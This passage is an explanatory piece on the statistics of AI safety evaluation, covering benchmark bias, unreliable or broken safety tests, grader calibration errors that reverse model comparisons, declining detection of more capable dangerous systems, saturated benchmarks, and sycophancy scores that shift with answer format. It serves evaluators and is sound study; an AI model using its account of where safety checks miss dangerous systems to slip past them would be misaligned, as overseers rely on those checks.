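The economist Joshua Gans argues that the difference between a benchmark and real use is partly predictable, not just another source of random error. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), he compares an AI system to a bridge whose pillars are the tasks it has mastered. Half the gaps between the pillars are two metres long and half are eight, so the average gap is five metres. But somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*.

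In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the system has the right answers at randomly scattered points. It estimates the answers in between, with an expected squared error proportional to the length of the gap. A random task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so its gap is on average twice as long as the average gap, and its expected squared error is twice what the average gap implies. Adding more known points shrinks the gaps but doesn't change this factor of two. A better system can therefore make fewer mistakes and still be just as uneven relative to its average.

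The factor of two applies to a benchmark that gives every gap the same weight. A benchmark that drew its tasks at random from real use would not have this bias. In the revised version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) states the general rule that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst.

Suppose a system fails on 2% of simple tasks and 20% of complex ones. Its failure rate will be 5.6% on a benchmark with 80% simple tasks, but 14.6% in an organisation whose work is 70% complex. Testing more items from the same benchmark would only narrow the error bars around 5.6%. Gans therefore asks developers to publish scores for each category of task, so that users can weight them to match their own work.

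Yu and colleagues similarly propose adjusting safety scores by multiplying the share of harmful requests a system answers by how common such requests are. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Weighting by the frequency of these topics in real conversations gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful or toxic content, a sixfold difference.

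Attackers look for the requests on which safeguards are weakest, so weighting requests by their past frequency will understate the risk. But uneven performance across tasks can work against an attacker when every step of a plan has to succeed. In the laboratory trial, AI raised the success rate for growing cells by about a quarter. If it had no effect on the other tasks, it would raise the chance of completing every task by no more than about a quarter, however well the models scored on average.

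### Whether the numbers are false precision

A sceptic can object that these methods make guesses look like measurements. The workshop's 58% averages two incompatible views of what puzzles show, and the forecasts for the laboratory trial were wrong by factors of about two and five. Readers may forget where such a number came from once a network has used it to calculate a result in millions of dollars.

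A release policy without numbers still relies on a prior and on a guess about how benchmark scores relate to harm. If a developer releases any system that lacks "significant" ability on a benchmark, someone has to decide which score counts as significant, and that choice depends on that guess. With the benchmark described earlier, the running example's prior and a release loss of 1,000, releasing after a clean result makes sense only if about 99% of dangerous systems have the skill, but that figure would not appear in the written policy.

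Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If a model instead predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and yearly losses do not change, the modellers have to explain why. Checking predictions this way works better for common crimes than for rare catastrophes, which leave few data. Even with cybercrime, AI systems and attacks are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell which system caused a change.

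The objection does count against reporting a single number, so it is better to keep the experts' separate estimates and check whether the decision depends on them. In the invented cyberattack case, the system adds $6.8 million of expected damage a year by Group B's estimate and $24.3 million by Group A's. If that were the only risk, both estimates would support releasing a system with benefits of $30 million a year and withholding one with benefits of $5 million. At $15 million, the two estimates would lead to different decisions, and the developer could then pay for a better measurement or choose the action with the less costly worst case.

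## When the test's reliability is itself unknown

The experts in the cybersecurity workshop disagreed about what a benchmark score means. A developer can also be unsure whether a test works on the system being tested. The software that runs the test might cut off long answers before the harmful part appears, or the test might lack a tool that a capable system would need to show its ability. If so, every result from that test has the same fault, and repeating the test will not reveal it.

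### Reliability as a second parent

An analyst can model the reliability of an expert or a machine in two ways, which Biedermann explains for forensic science in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy* (2025). The analyst can write fixed error rates into the table for the result, as the running example does with 0.8 and 0.9. If the validation data are too limited for that, the analyst can add reliability to the diagram as a separate uncertain node.

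The evaluation result then has two parents, the hidden state and the test's reliability. No arrow joins the parents, so before any result arrives, learning that the test is broken would not change the developer's view of the system. Observing a result makes the two dependent, so a developer who strongly suspects that a system is dangerous has reason to doubt the test if it gives a clean result.

Suppose the test's specificity is 0.9, as before, but its sensitivity is either 0.95 or 0.1, with equal probability. In the second case the test is broken, because it raises an alarm for 10% of systems whether they are dangerous or safe. A dangerous system then tests clean with probability 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475. A clean result lowers the probability of danger from the prior of 0.1 to 0.055.

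A test known to have a sensitivity of 0.525, the average of the two values, would give exactly the same answer. A developer who plans to run the doubtful test only once can therefore use the average and ignore the spread between the two values. In the running example, the doubtful test is worth 3.35 units.

### Repeated results share the same unknown

That is no longer true when the developer runs the test again. If the two results were independent, a dangerous system would pass twice with probability 0.475² = 0.226, and the probability of danger would fall to 0.030. But both results come from the same test, which either works both times or is broken both times. The true probability of passing twice is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.406, and the probability of danger is still 0.053.

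In general, the probability that a dangerous system passes twice is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate. Here the variance is 0.181, nearly as large as the squared average of 0.226. An analyst who puts only the average into the model therefore overstates how strongly a second clean result indicates safety.

Further repetition hardly helps. Suppose there are 1,000 cases like this one: 50 with a dangerous system and a working test, 50 with a dangerous system and a broken test, and 900 with a safe system. Repeating the test soon raises an alarm in nearly all of the first 50. The other 50 dangerous systems are as likely to keep passing as the 900 safe ones, because a broken test passes any system as often as a working test passes a safe one. Among cases with long clean runs, the system is therefore dangerous in about 50 of 950, or 1 in 19.

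No number of clean results can take the probability of danger below this floor of about 0.053. Expressed as odds, the floor is the prior odds times the probability that the test is broken. The floor is exact only when a broken test is completely uninformative. If the worse sensitivity were 0.3 instead of 0.1, five clean results would lower the probability of danger to 0.016, and more would lower it further.

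At the running example's losses, the floor of 0.053 does not prevent release, because it is below the release threshold of 0.091. At a release loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0099, and no number of clean results from this test can justify release. Repeated clean results could justify release at that loss only if the initial probability that the test is broken were below 0.09. A single clean result would be enough only if that probability were below 0.036.

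### When a clean record points to a broken test

A broken test might instead report clean every time, for example because its grader cannot read the system's output format and marks everything harmless. If the other figures stay the same, the probability of danger is 0.058 after one clean result, 0.065 after five and 0.090 after twenty. With further clean results, the probability rises back toward the prior of 0.1.

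A working test sometimes raises false alarms. With a specificity of 0.9, it has a 0.88 probability of raising at least one in twenty runs on a safe system. Twenty clean results are therefore much more likely if the test is stuck than if it works, even if the system is safe. The probability that the test is stuck rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after five clean results and to 0.90 after twenty.

By then a working test would almost certainly have flagged a dangerous system, so nearly all the remaining danger lies in the cases where the test is stuck. In those cases the results carry no information, and the probability of danger is still 0.1. The overall probability of danger is therefore about 0.1 times the probability that the test is stuck. With the running example's losses, the developer should release the system after twenty clean results but hold it after twenty-one.

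The long-run outcome depends on whether a broken test passes systems more or less often than a working test passes safe ones. The table shows the probability of danger for three kinds of broken test, assuming a working test passes 90% of safe systems.

| How often a broken test reports clean | After 1 clean result | After 5 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0 |
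| 90% | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 100% | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

If a broken test raises more false alarms than a working one, a long record without alarms is evidence that the test works, and the developer can eventually be confident that the system is safe. But if a broken test raises fewer false alarms, the same record is evidence that the test is broken. To interpret such a record, an evaluator therefore needs to know how the test is likely to break, not just its average accuracy.

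If a working test never gave false alarms, safe systems would always test clean, so a perfect record would no longer be surprising. The probability of danger would then not return to the prior, but it would still not fall below a floor, which is again 1/19.

### Repeating one test or using two

Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, argue that the variety-of-evidence thesis is "not sacrosanct" when the instruments may be unreliable. Philosophers of science use this name for the principle that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of uniform evidence. The principle underlies the obvious remedy for doubt about one test, which is to use a different one.

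*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives the full model. An instrument is reliable with probability r, and a reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A positive report is one that supports the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a system is safe, a positive report is a clean result, and a is the pass rate of an unreliable test.

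Suppose a developer gets two clean results from one such test. A safe system produces them with probability r + (1 − r)a², and a dangerous one with probability (1 − r)a². Writing o for the reliability odds, r ÷ (1 − r), the two results divide the odds of danger by

1 + o ÷ a²

If the results come from two different tests, with the same r and a and independent reliabilities, each result divides the odds by 1 + o ÷ a. Together they divide the odds by

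(1 + o ÷ a)² = 1 + 2o ÷ a + o² ÷ a²

Repeating one test is better when the first expression is larger. Subtracting 1 from both and multiplying by a² ÷ o leaves the condition

o + 2a < 1

So two passes from one test are stronger evidence than one pass from each of two independent tests when the odds that a test is reliable, plus twice the pass rate of a broken test, are below 1. Bovens and Hartmann explain this as a balance between two considerations. Independent tests are less likely to be wrong together, but agreement between two results from one test is also evidence that the test is not giving random answers. The second consideration matters more when the test is initially unlikely to be reliable (a low r) and when a test giving random answers would seldom produce two passes (a low a).

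For example, if r and a are both 0.2, the sum is 0.65. With a prior probability of danger of 0.1, two clean results from one test lower that probability to 0.015, and one clean result from each of two tests lowers it to 0.021. If a is instead 0.9, so that a broken test passes 90% of systems, the sum is 2.05 and using two tests lowers the probability more, to 0.064 compared with 0.078 for one test.

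A broken safety test usually passes systems, because most faults, such as missing tools or prompts that the system never properly receives, cause the test to find less harm. If a broken test's pass rate is 0.5 or more, the condition fails for every value of r. For clean results, then, the model that challenges the variety-of-evidence thesis supports the usual advice to use a different test.

Alarms can be different because, if the hypothesis is that the system is *dangerous*, a is the probability that a broken test raises an alarm, which may be low. If a is 0.1, the condition holds whenever the developer puts the probability that the test is reliable below 0.44. A developer who distrusts a test that has just raised an alarm may then learn more by running it again than by switching to a different test that is equally doubtful.

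### What different tests are worth

The doubtful test, whose sensitivity is either 0.95 or 0.1, shows how much using different tests can be worth to a decision. After one clean result, a second run of the same test is worth nothing, because even an alarm would leave the probability of danger at only 0.078, low enough for release. The probability stays low because a working test would rarely have missed a dangerous system the first time, and an alarm from a broken test is uninformative.

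A second test of the same quality, whose reliability is independent of the first test's, is worth 1.68 units per system. An alarm from it raises the probability of danger to 0.24, so the developer would hold the system. When the release loss is 1,000, no number of runs of one such test can justify release, but one clean result from each of four different tests can.

The odds have no floor here only because the tests' reliabilities are independent. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the formula for sources that each have their own reliability variable. Each agreeing report multiplies the odds by the same factor, so enough reports can push the odds arbitrarily low. If one fault can disable several tests, however, the floor returns. For the broken tests considered here, it equals the prior odds multiplied by the probability that all the tests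 are broken.

If two tests are each broken with probability 0.5 and their faults are independent, both are broken with probability 0.25, and the floor on the probability of danger is 1/37. If both tests use the same grader and only the grader can fail, both are broken with probability 0.5, and the floor is back at 1/19. Without any information about how the faults are related, the probability that both tests are broken could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

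The same arithmetic arises in safety cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses arguments in which several claims must all be true. If the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. A more cautious rule, which allows for correlation, adds up the doubts about each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, partly because an argument may contain several claims that address the same concern in different ways. Adding such a claim can raise confidence in the conclusion, but under both rules it can only lower it.

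### Broken tests that are biased

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers, but many real faults push results in one direction. Claveau built a different model on this objection in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013). According to Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, an unreliable source in his model is biased and always gives a positive report, whatever the truth.

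That is the always-clean test again, with a equal to 1. In the comparison above, a second clean result from the same test then adds nothing, because two results divide the odds of danger by 1 + o, as one does. A clean result from a different test divides the odds again. Osimani and Landes count Claveau's model among those in which the thesis can still fail, but for other reasons, so his objection changes when the thesis fails but doesn't show that it always holds.

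Osimani and Landes relax both extremes. Their reliable source makes random errors, and their biased source leans towards positive reports but sometimes gives negative ones. They have in mind medical studies with commercial sponsors, which are more likely to find that a drug is safe and effective. In this model, repetition can again beat variety. Which is better depends only on whether a positive report from the biased source is stronger or weaker evidence than one from the reliable source, and not on the prior probability of bias.

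Repetition is better when the biased source gives the stronger evidence. With the running example's error rates, a clean result is 0.22 times as probable for a dangerous system as for a safe one. If a lenient version of the test passed every safe system, its clean results would be stronger evidence only if it missed fewer than 22% of dangerous ones. Few evaluators would call such a test broken. Osimani and Landes's model also favours variety for tests that become worse at telling dangerous systems from safe ones when they break.

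### A second skill on the same test platform

Testing for different things does not help if the doubt is about something the tests share, such as the instrument. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second positive report from the same instrument can lower confidence in a hypothesis if it concerns a different consequence of the hypothesis from the first. A second positive report about the same consequence always raises confidence, because a reliable instrument never errs.

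This could happen with the skills discussed earlier, which 90% of dangerous systems have but only 30% of safe ones. Suppose a test platform checks for two such skills, which occur independently of each other among dangerous systems and among safe ones. The platform is equally likely to detect both skills perfectly or to always report clean. One clean result lowers the probability of danger from 0.1 to 0.067, but a second clean result raises it to 0.070.

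A working platform would find at least one of the two skills in about half of all safe systems, so finding neither is a reason to suspect the platform. The effect is small here, but it is the opposite of what a developer would expect if they counted each clean result as further evidence in the system's favour. Bovens and Hartmann find this effect most often when the instrument is probably unreliable, usually gives positive reports when it is broken, and tests for things that are uncommon even when the hypothesis is true.

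### Doubtful oracles

The model so far makes a fault in the test no more likely for a dangerous system than for a safe one. That may be wrong if confidence in the system's safety and confidence in the test rest on the same assumption. Suppose the test is free of the always-clean fault with probability 0.5 if the system is safe but only 0.2 if it is dangerous, perhaps because the safeguards and the test both rely on the same mistaken account of how attackers work. A clean result then lowers the probability of danger only to 0.087, compared with 0.058 if the test worked with probability 0.5 in both cases.

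Bovens and Hartmann study this link through the theory that supports an instrument. They conclude that if a hypothesis is already highly probable, as the system's safety is in the running example, it is better for the supporting theory to be independent of it. They also find that when an expert gives a good reason to trust an instrument, the instrument's positive report can confirm the hypothesis less than it would have without the expert. This can happen when the expert's reason is tied to the hypothesis.

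Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem with the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each test output is correct. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an expert who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The oracle may be wrong, and Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a wrong oracle passes every output. The specification, which states what the system should do, may also be wrong, and errors in the two tend to occur together.

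In one numerical example, the expert starts with 0.996 confidence that the claim is true. That confidence falls to 0.668 after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

The expert's starting beliefs explain the fall. If the specification was correct, the expert expected an imperfect system to fail roughly four times in 10,000 demands. That rate easily satisfies the claim, but it would produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. Observing none therefore raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and a system built to a faulty specification is more likely to be dangerous. The absence of expected failures has the same role here as the absence of false alarms had in the running example.

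### Arguments with two legs

One response to such doubts is to support a safety claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. In Littlewood and Wright's model, one leg is testing and the other is formal verification that the software meets its specification. They compare the two legs to backup components. A system that works whenever either of two components works is at least as reliable as the better component, so one might expect two arguments to give at least as much confidence as the stronger one.

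Often they do. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, about a third of the correct figure, because it counts the expert's initial confidence in the system twice.

The doubt also depends on how the two possible faults are related. In this example, unusually, the expert thinks a faulty oracle is less likely when the specification is faulty. If the two faults were unrelated, the doubt with both legs would be about 0.07.

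But a second leg can also reduce confidence, even if it would raise confidence on its own. In the clearest example, the expert begins with a confidence of 0.80. A successful verification alone raises it to 0.966, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 0.9996. With both, it is 0.967, so adding the verification to the tests raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

This expert was almost certain that the specification was correct, but thought that a system built to a correct specification had less than a 1% chance of passing verification. Littlewood and Wright assume that any system passes verification against a faulty specification. A pass is therefore over 100 times as likely if the specification is faulty, and the probability of a faulty specification rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the system also passes verification.

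Littlewood and Wright found these examples by numerical search. They say that some of the beliefs may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. Their cautious assumptions about faulty oracles and specifications also make the effect stronger. Still, the examples show that an assessor cannot assume that more good news always increases confidence, and has to work out how probable the good news would be if the test were faulty.

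### Favourable tests that lower confidence

Passing more tests can never lower confidence that the system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test in Littlewood and Wright's model, so the probability of perfection after a clean record is its prior probability divided by the probability of the record, which cannot be less than the prior. Passing more tests can lower confidence in the weaker claim that failures are rare, because such a system should still fail occasionally.

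Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find the same division when they calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor's stated beliefs allow. If the software must have some faults, possible correlation between tests eventually makes this confidence fall, as described earlier. Their possible explanations for a long run of successes include tests that happened to be easy, an error in generating the tests, and an oracle that misses failures.

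If the software may have no faults, confidence keeps rising but stops short of certainty. For an assessor who gives a probability of 0.7 to fault-free software and, say, 0.1 to positive correlation, the ceiling is about 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. The same calculation gives the floor of 1/19 on the probability of danger in the running example. There, the probability of a safe system is 0.9 and the probability of a dangerous system and a broken test is 0.05, so confidence in safety cannot exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or 18/19.

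Salako and Zhao also show that a few failures can help build confidence. If every outcome had to match the one before, a record could not contain both successes and failures, so early failures followed by successes rule out perfect correlation. A long run of later successes can then bring confidence close to certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed. If the assessor initially believed too strongly in correlation, confidence stays at zero however many successes follow.

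A single alarm has a similar effect when the test may be stuck on "clean". Three clean results leave the probability of danger at 0.060, but two clean results and one alarm lower it to 0.003. The alarm proves that the test is not stuck, and a working test would probably have raised more than one alarm for a dangerous system. This holds only for that fault. If a broken test instead raises alarms at random for 10% of systems, the same three results leave the probability of danger at 0.054.

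Salako and Zhao advise assessors to gather enough evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations before a long test campaign begins. They show that without this evidence, the campaign may be futile no matter how well the software performs.

### Testing the test

The most direct evidence of a test's reliability comes from running it on cases whose answer is known. Bovens and Hartmann illustrate this calibration with a doubtful method for dating archaeological objects. The archaeologist tries the method on objects with dates carved into them, and trusts it more if it gets those dates right. For cases where no such objects exist, Bovens and Hartmann model calibration against other instruments that may themselves be unreliable.

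For a danger test, the equivalent is to run it on positive controls. In the earlier example, the test has a sensitivity of either 0.95 or 0.1, and the release loss is 1,000. If the test raises an alarm on one control, the probability that it works rises from 0.5 to 0.905. That is still slightly too low to permit release, because the floor on the probability of danger is then 0.0105, above the release threshold of 0.0099. An alarm on a second control raises the probability that the test works to 0.989. A single clean result on the new system then lowers the probability of danger to 0.007, and the developer can release it.

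Two checks on known cases can therefore justify a release that no number of clean results from the same test could. Before the developer knows how the checks will turn out, the combination of both checks and one run of the test on the new system is worth about 1 unit, while any number of runs without the checks is worth nothing. If the test may be stuck on "clean", one alarm on a known case rules that out.

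These figures are valid only if a test that works on the controls also works on the new system. The test may detect the dangerous capability in the controls but miss it in the new system if the controls are older or weaker models, or models trained to show the capability openly.

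## When error rates differ from one tested system to another

A grader's error rates may also differ for a new system. Labelling answers is slow, so evaluators would like to measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every system. This practice, *shared calibration*, assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly harmful, not on which system wrote it. Lee and colleagues need the same assumption when they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to answers from a new source.

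A grader's error rates can differ between systems for ordinary reasons. Suppose a grader catches 90% of an old system's harmful answers but only 60% of a new system's, because the new one writes in more technical language. The grader also wrongly flags 20% of harmless answers from both. If 20% of the old system's answers and 30% of the new one's are harmful, the grader flags 34% of the old system's answers and 32% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the old system's error rates gives estimated harm rates of 20% and 17%. The developer would conclude that the new system is slightly safer, although it gives harmful answers 50% more often.

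### A comparison with the wrong sign

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found an error of this kind in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A larger model, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler could check these judgments against the answer key, and used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

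The table shows the results for biology. The last column uses the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers for both models, as an evaluator would if only the older of two systems had labelled answers. The figures are medians over resampled data, so the difference in that column is not exactly one model's figure minus the other's.

| | True accuracy | Raw judge score | Score with shared calibration |
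|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.766 | 0.699 | 0.244 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.718 | 0.826 | 0.577 |
| Gemma minus Qwen | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but the raw scores favoured Qwen, and the correction made the error much larger. The corrected 95% interval ran from −0.49 to −0.19, so an evaluator would have been wrongly confident that Qwen was more accurate.

The difference arose mostly because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's. It did poorly on wrong solutions from both models, rejecting 40% of Qwen's and 35% of Gemma's. Youden's J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

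Shared calibration cannot repair such a comparison. The Rogan–Gladen correction adds the same specificity term to both scores, so the term disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other:

corrected difference = raw difference ÷ J

With Qwen's J, this is −0.127 ÷ 0.38, or about −0.33. Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 makes a difference larger but keeps its sign, so if the raw difference has the wrong sign, the corrected one will too.

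Fiedler also derives the error in a single system's estimate. Let A be the system under test, θ its true accuracy, and B the system that supplied the calibration labels. In large samples, the error is

[θ × (sensitivity for A − sensitivity for B) − (1 − θ) × (specificity for A − specificity for B)] ÷ J for B

Here sensitivity is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. For Gemma the formula gives −0.46, which accounts for most of the fall from 0.766 to 0.244. The rest is sampling noise, which a low J also magnifies. The estimate for Qwen was 0.14 too low even with its own labels.

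Even with labelled answers from both models, neither method estimated the difference well. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied with each model's own error rates, gave a difference of −0.002, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.53, which is too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which needs labelled answers from each model, got the sign right but estimated the difference at +0.149, three times its true size, and its interval did not contain the true value.

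The models were small and the judge was weak, so the size of the error may not be typical. But the same mistake occurred with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, where the shared-calibration estimate was −0.218.

### Checking a calibration before reusing it

Fiedler proposes that evaluators estimate J separately for each system and report the difference with a confidence interval. In biology, the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, a clear warning that J differed between the systems.

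On the mathematics questions, comparing J between the models would not have revealed a problem. Under the Gemma judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference comfortably included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only +0.003, but shared calibration estimated the difference as −0.057, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for shared calibration, and warns that comparisons between nearly equal systems are especially fragile.

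A grader's error rates can also differ between two systems when J does not. A grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 on one system, and 0.8 and 0.9 on another, has a J of 0.7 on both. By Fiedler's formula, reusing the first pair of rates for the second system shifts its estimate by 14 points. Similarly, on the engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, a difference much larger than the noise, while the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared-calibration estimate was +0.208 when the true value was +0.012. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer than comparing J alone.

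Either check needs labelled answers from every system, which brings back much of the labelling that shared calibration was meant to avoid. There may also be too few labels to detect a damaging difference. For example, an evaluator might use the earlier grader, which has a specificity of 0.8, and label 200 answers from each of two systems, with about 157 harmless answers in each set. A fall in specificity to 0.71 on the second system would be within the 95% margin of error, yet it would raise that system's estimated harm rate by about ten percentage points.

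Error rates can differ between systems because of the tasks as well as the graders. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook that applies the statistics of educational testing to AI, describes how to check for this. A test item shows *differential item functioning* if equally able systems from two groups have different chances of solving it. For example, a mathematics question might be easier for one company's models because they handle its notation better. To check an item, the evaluator sorts systems into bands by total score and compares the two groups' success on the item within each band.

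This check finds items that differ from the rest of the test. If every item favours the same group, the total scores have the same bias and no item stands out. The check also needs many systems in each group, but a release decision usually concerns only one.

### Detection that weakens as danger grows

Differences that follow capability are the most worrying, because the systems most likely to be dangerous may also be the hardest to catch. Suppose a test detects 90% of moderately capable dangerous systems but only 30% of highly capable ones. If four-fifths of the positive controls are moderately capable and the rest highly capable, the measured sensitivity is 0.78. If four-fifths of the dangerous systems being tested are highly capable, the actual sensitivity is 0.42. In the running example, the probability of danger after a clean result is then 0.067, rather than the 0.026 calculated from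 the measured sensitivity.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a simple model of how detection depends on capability. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators have tests along it. A system's estimated danger is the highest level at which any test shows the danger. A regulator or developer sets a threshold on the scale and wants to know when a system crosses it.

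Let k be the detection rate, a measure of how thorough testing is at a given level. Divide the scale into narrow bands of width w. If a system has reached a band, the tests there detect it with probability k × w and miss it with probability 1 − k × w. A system that has gone a distance d past the threshold has passed through d ÷ w bands, and evaluators overlook the crossing only if the tests miss in all of them. That has probability (1 − k × w)^(d ÷ w), which approaches e^(−kd) as the bands become narrower. So

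chance of noticing the crossing = 1 − e^(−k × d)

A system one unit past the threshold has a 0.86 chance of being noticed if k is 2, but only a 0.10 chance if k is 0.1. For the chance to reach 0.8, the system must be about 0.8 units past the threshold if k is 2 and about 16 units past it if k is 0.1.

These chances are sensitivities, so they can be used directly in the release decision. The model has no false alarms, so specificity is 1. With a prior of 0.1, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 0.015 if k is 2, but only to 0.091 if k is 0.1. The latter is almost exactly the release threshold, so in that case the test is worth practically nothing.

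When k varies along the scale, the exponent is the sum of k times width over each stretch between the threshold and the system's true level. Bova and colleagues consider a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Evaluators lack tests for the most severe dangers, so k drops to 0.1 at level 6. If k is 2 before the drop, the chance of never noticing the crossing, even once systems reach level 10, is about 0.1. If k is 0.5 before the drop, the chance is about 0.4. If the threshold lies beyond the level where k drops, the chance exceeds 0.8.

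Putting all the good tests above the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because evaluators would have little idea how close a system was to the threshold before it crossed. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They expect competition to work against this, because it shifts money towards releasing systems and leaves less time to build harder tests.

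The formula probably understates the chance of missing a system far past the threshold, because one unknown fault can weaken the tests in every band, just as it can spoil every run of a repeated test. Suppose k is the same along the whole scale and is equally likely to be 2 or 0.1. Three units past the threshold, the chance of a miss is 0.37, whereas using the average k of 1.05 gives 0.04.

### Tests at the end of their range

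A test can also lose accuracy because it is too easy. In the standard model that Truong and Koyejo use, an item gives the most information about a system that has an even chance of solving it. The item's *information* is P × (1 − P), where P is the system's chance of success, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

A hundred items that a system solves half the time give 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.2 on the model's ability scale. If the system solves them 95% of the time, they give only 4.75 units and a standard error of 0.46. At 98%, the standard error is 0.71. Adding more easy items helps very little. The test's average accuracy across systems can hide this problem because most of those systems are weaker.

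METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has run into this limit. It measures a system's *time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds 50% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve to the system's successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In September 2026, METR warned on that page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

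In January, METR (2026) had made the test harder by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Thirty-one tasks is also a small sample. If a system had an even chance of completing each one, its success rate on them would have a standard error of nine percentage points.

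Errors in the estimated task lengths make the problem worse. In March, METR (2026) said that they would generally push the 50% horizon upwards for the most capable systems, probably because noise in the lengths flattens the fitted curve. These systems can already do most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes crosses 50% at a longer task length. One correction would lower the horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

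Overestimating the horizon is cautious if a long horizon counts as evidence of danger, but the horizon may still be a poor guide to other skills. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, according to METR's note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026).

In a decision model, a score at the top of a test's range means that the system is at least that capable. A saturated test can still correctly flag a dangerous system if the capability level at which systems become dangerous lies within the range. If that level lies above the range, strong systems get much the same score whether they are dangerous or safe, so the developer learns only that the system is strong and has to take the probability of danger from the prior for strong systems.

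### Test set-up and answer format

Two evaluators can give the same system the same questions and get different scores because they set up the test differently. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models on matched questions in two formats, one where they chose from a list of answers and one where they answered freely. One set of 70 questions measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. The table gives the share of answers that were not sycophantic.

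| Model | Free answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 57% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 54% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 15% |

If a developer required a score of 50%, only GPT-5.2 would pass the multiple-choice version, while three of the five models would pass the free-answer version. The format also changes which model scores highest. Free answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 3 points and Opus 4.6's by 33, and the average rise on a benchmark of social bias was only 4.8 points. An evaluator therefore can't correct for format by adding a fixed amount to every score.

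In this comparison, a program marked the multiple-choice answers by matching the letter, and a language model judged the free ones. Some of the difference may come from the judge, so the result does not show that the models behave better when they answer freely. If the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, the comparison fails in the same way as Fiedler's biology comparison.

The software around a model, its *scaffold*, can have similarly uneven effects. Gringras tested a common scaffold that splits a request into parts, sends each part to a separate model call, and combines the results. On the larger sycophancy test, this scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Testing every system with the same scaffold therefore doesn't make their error rates equal.

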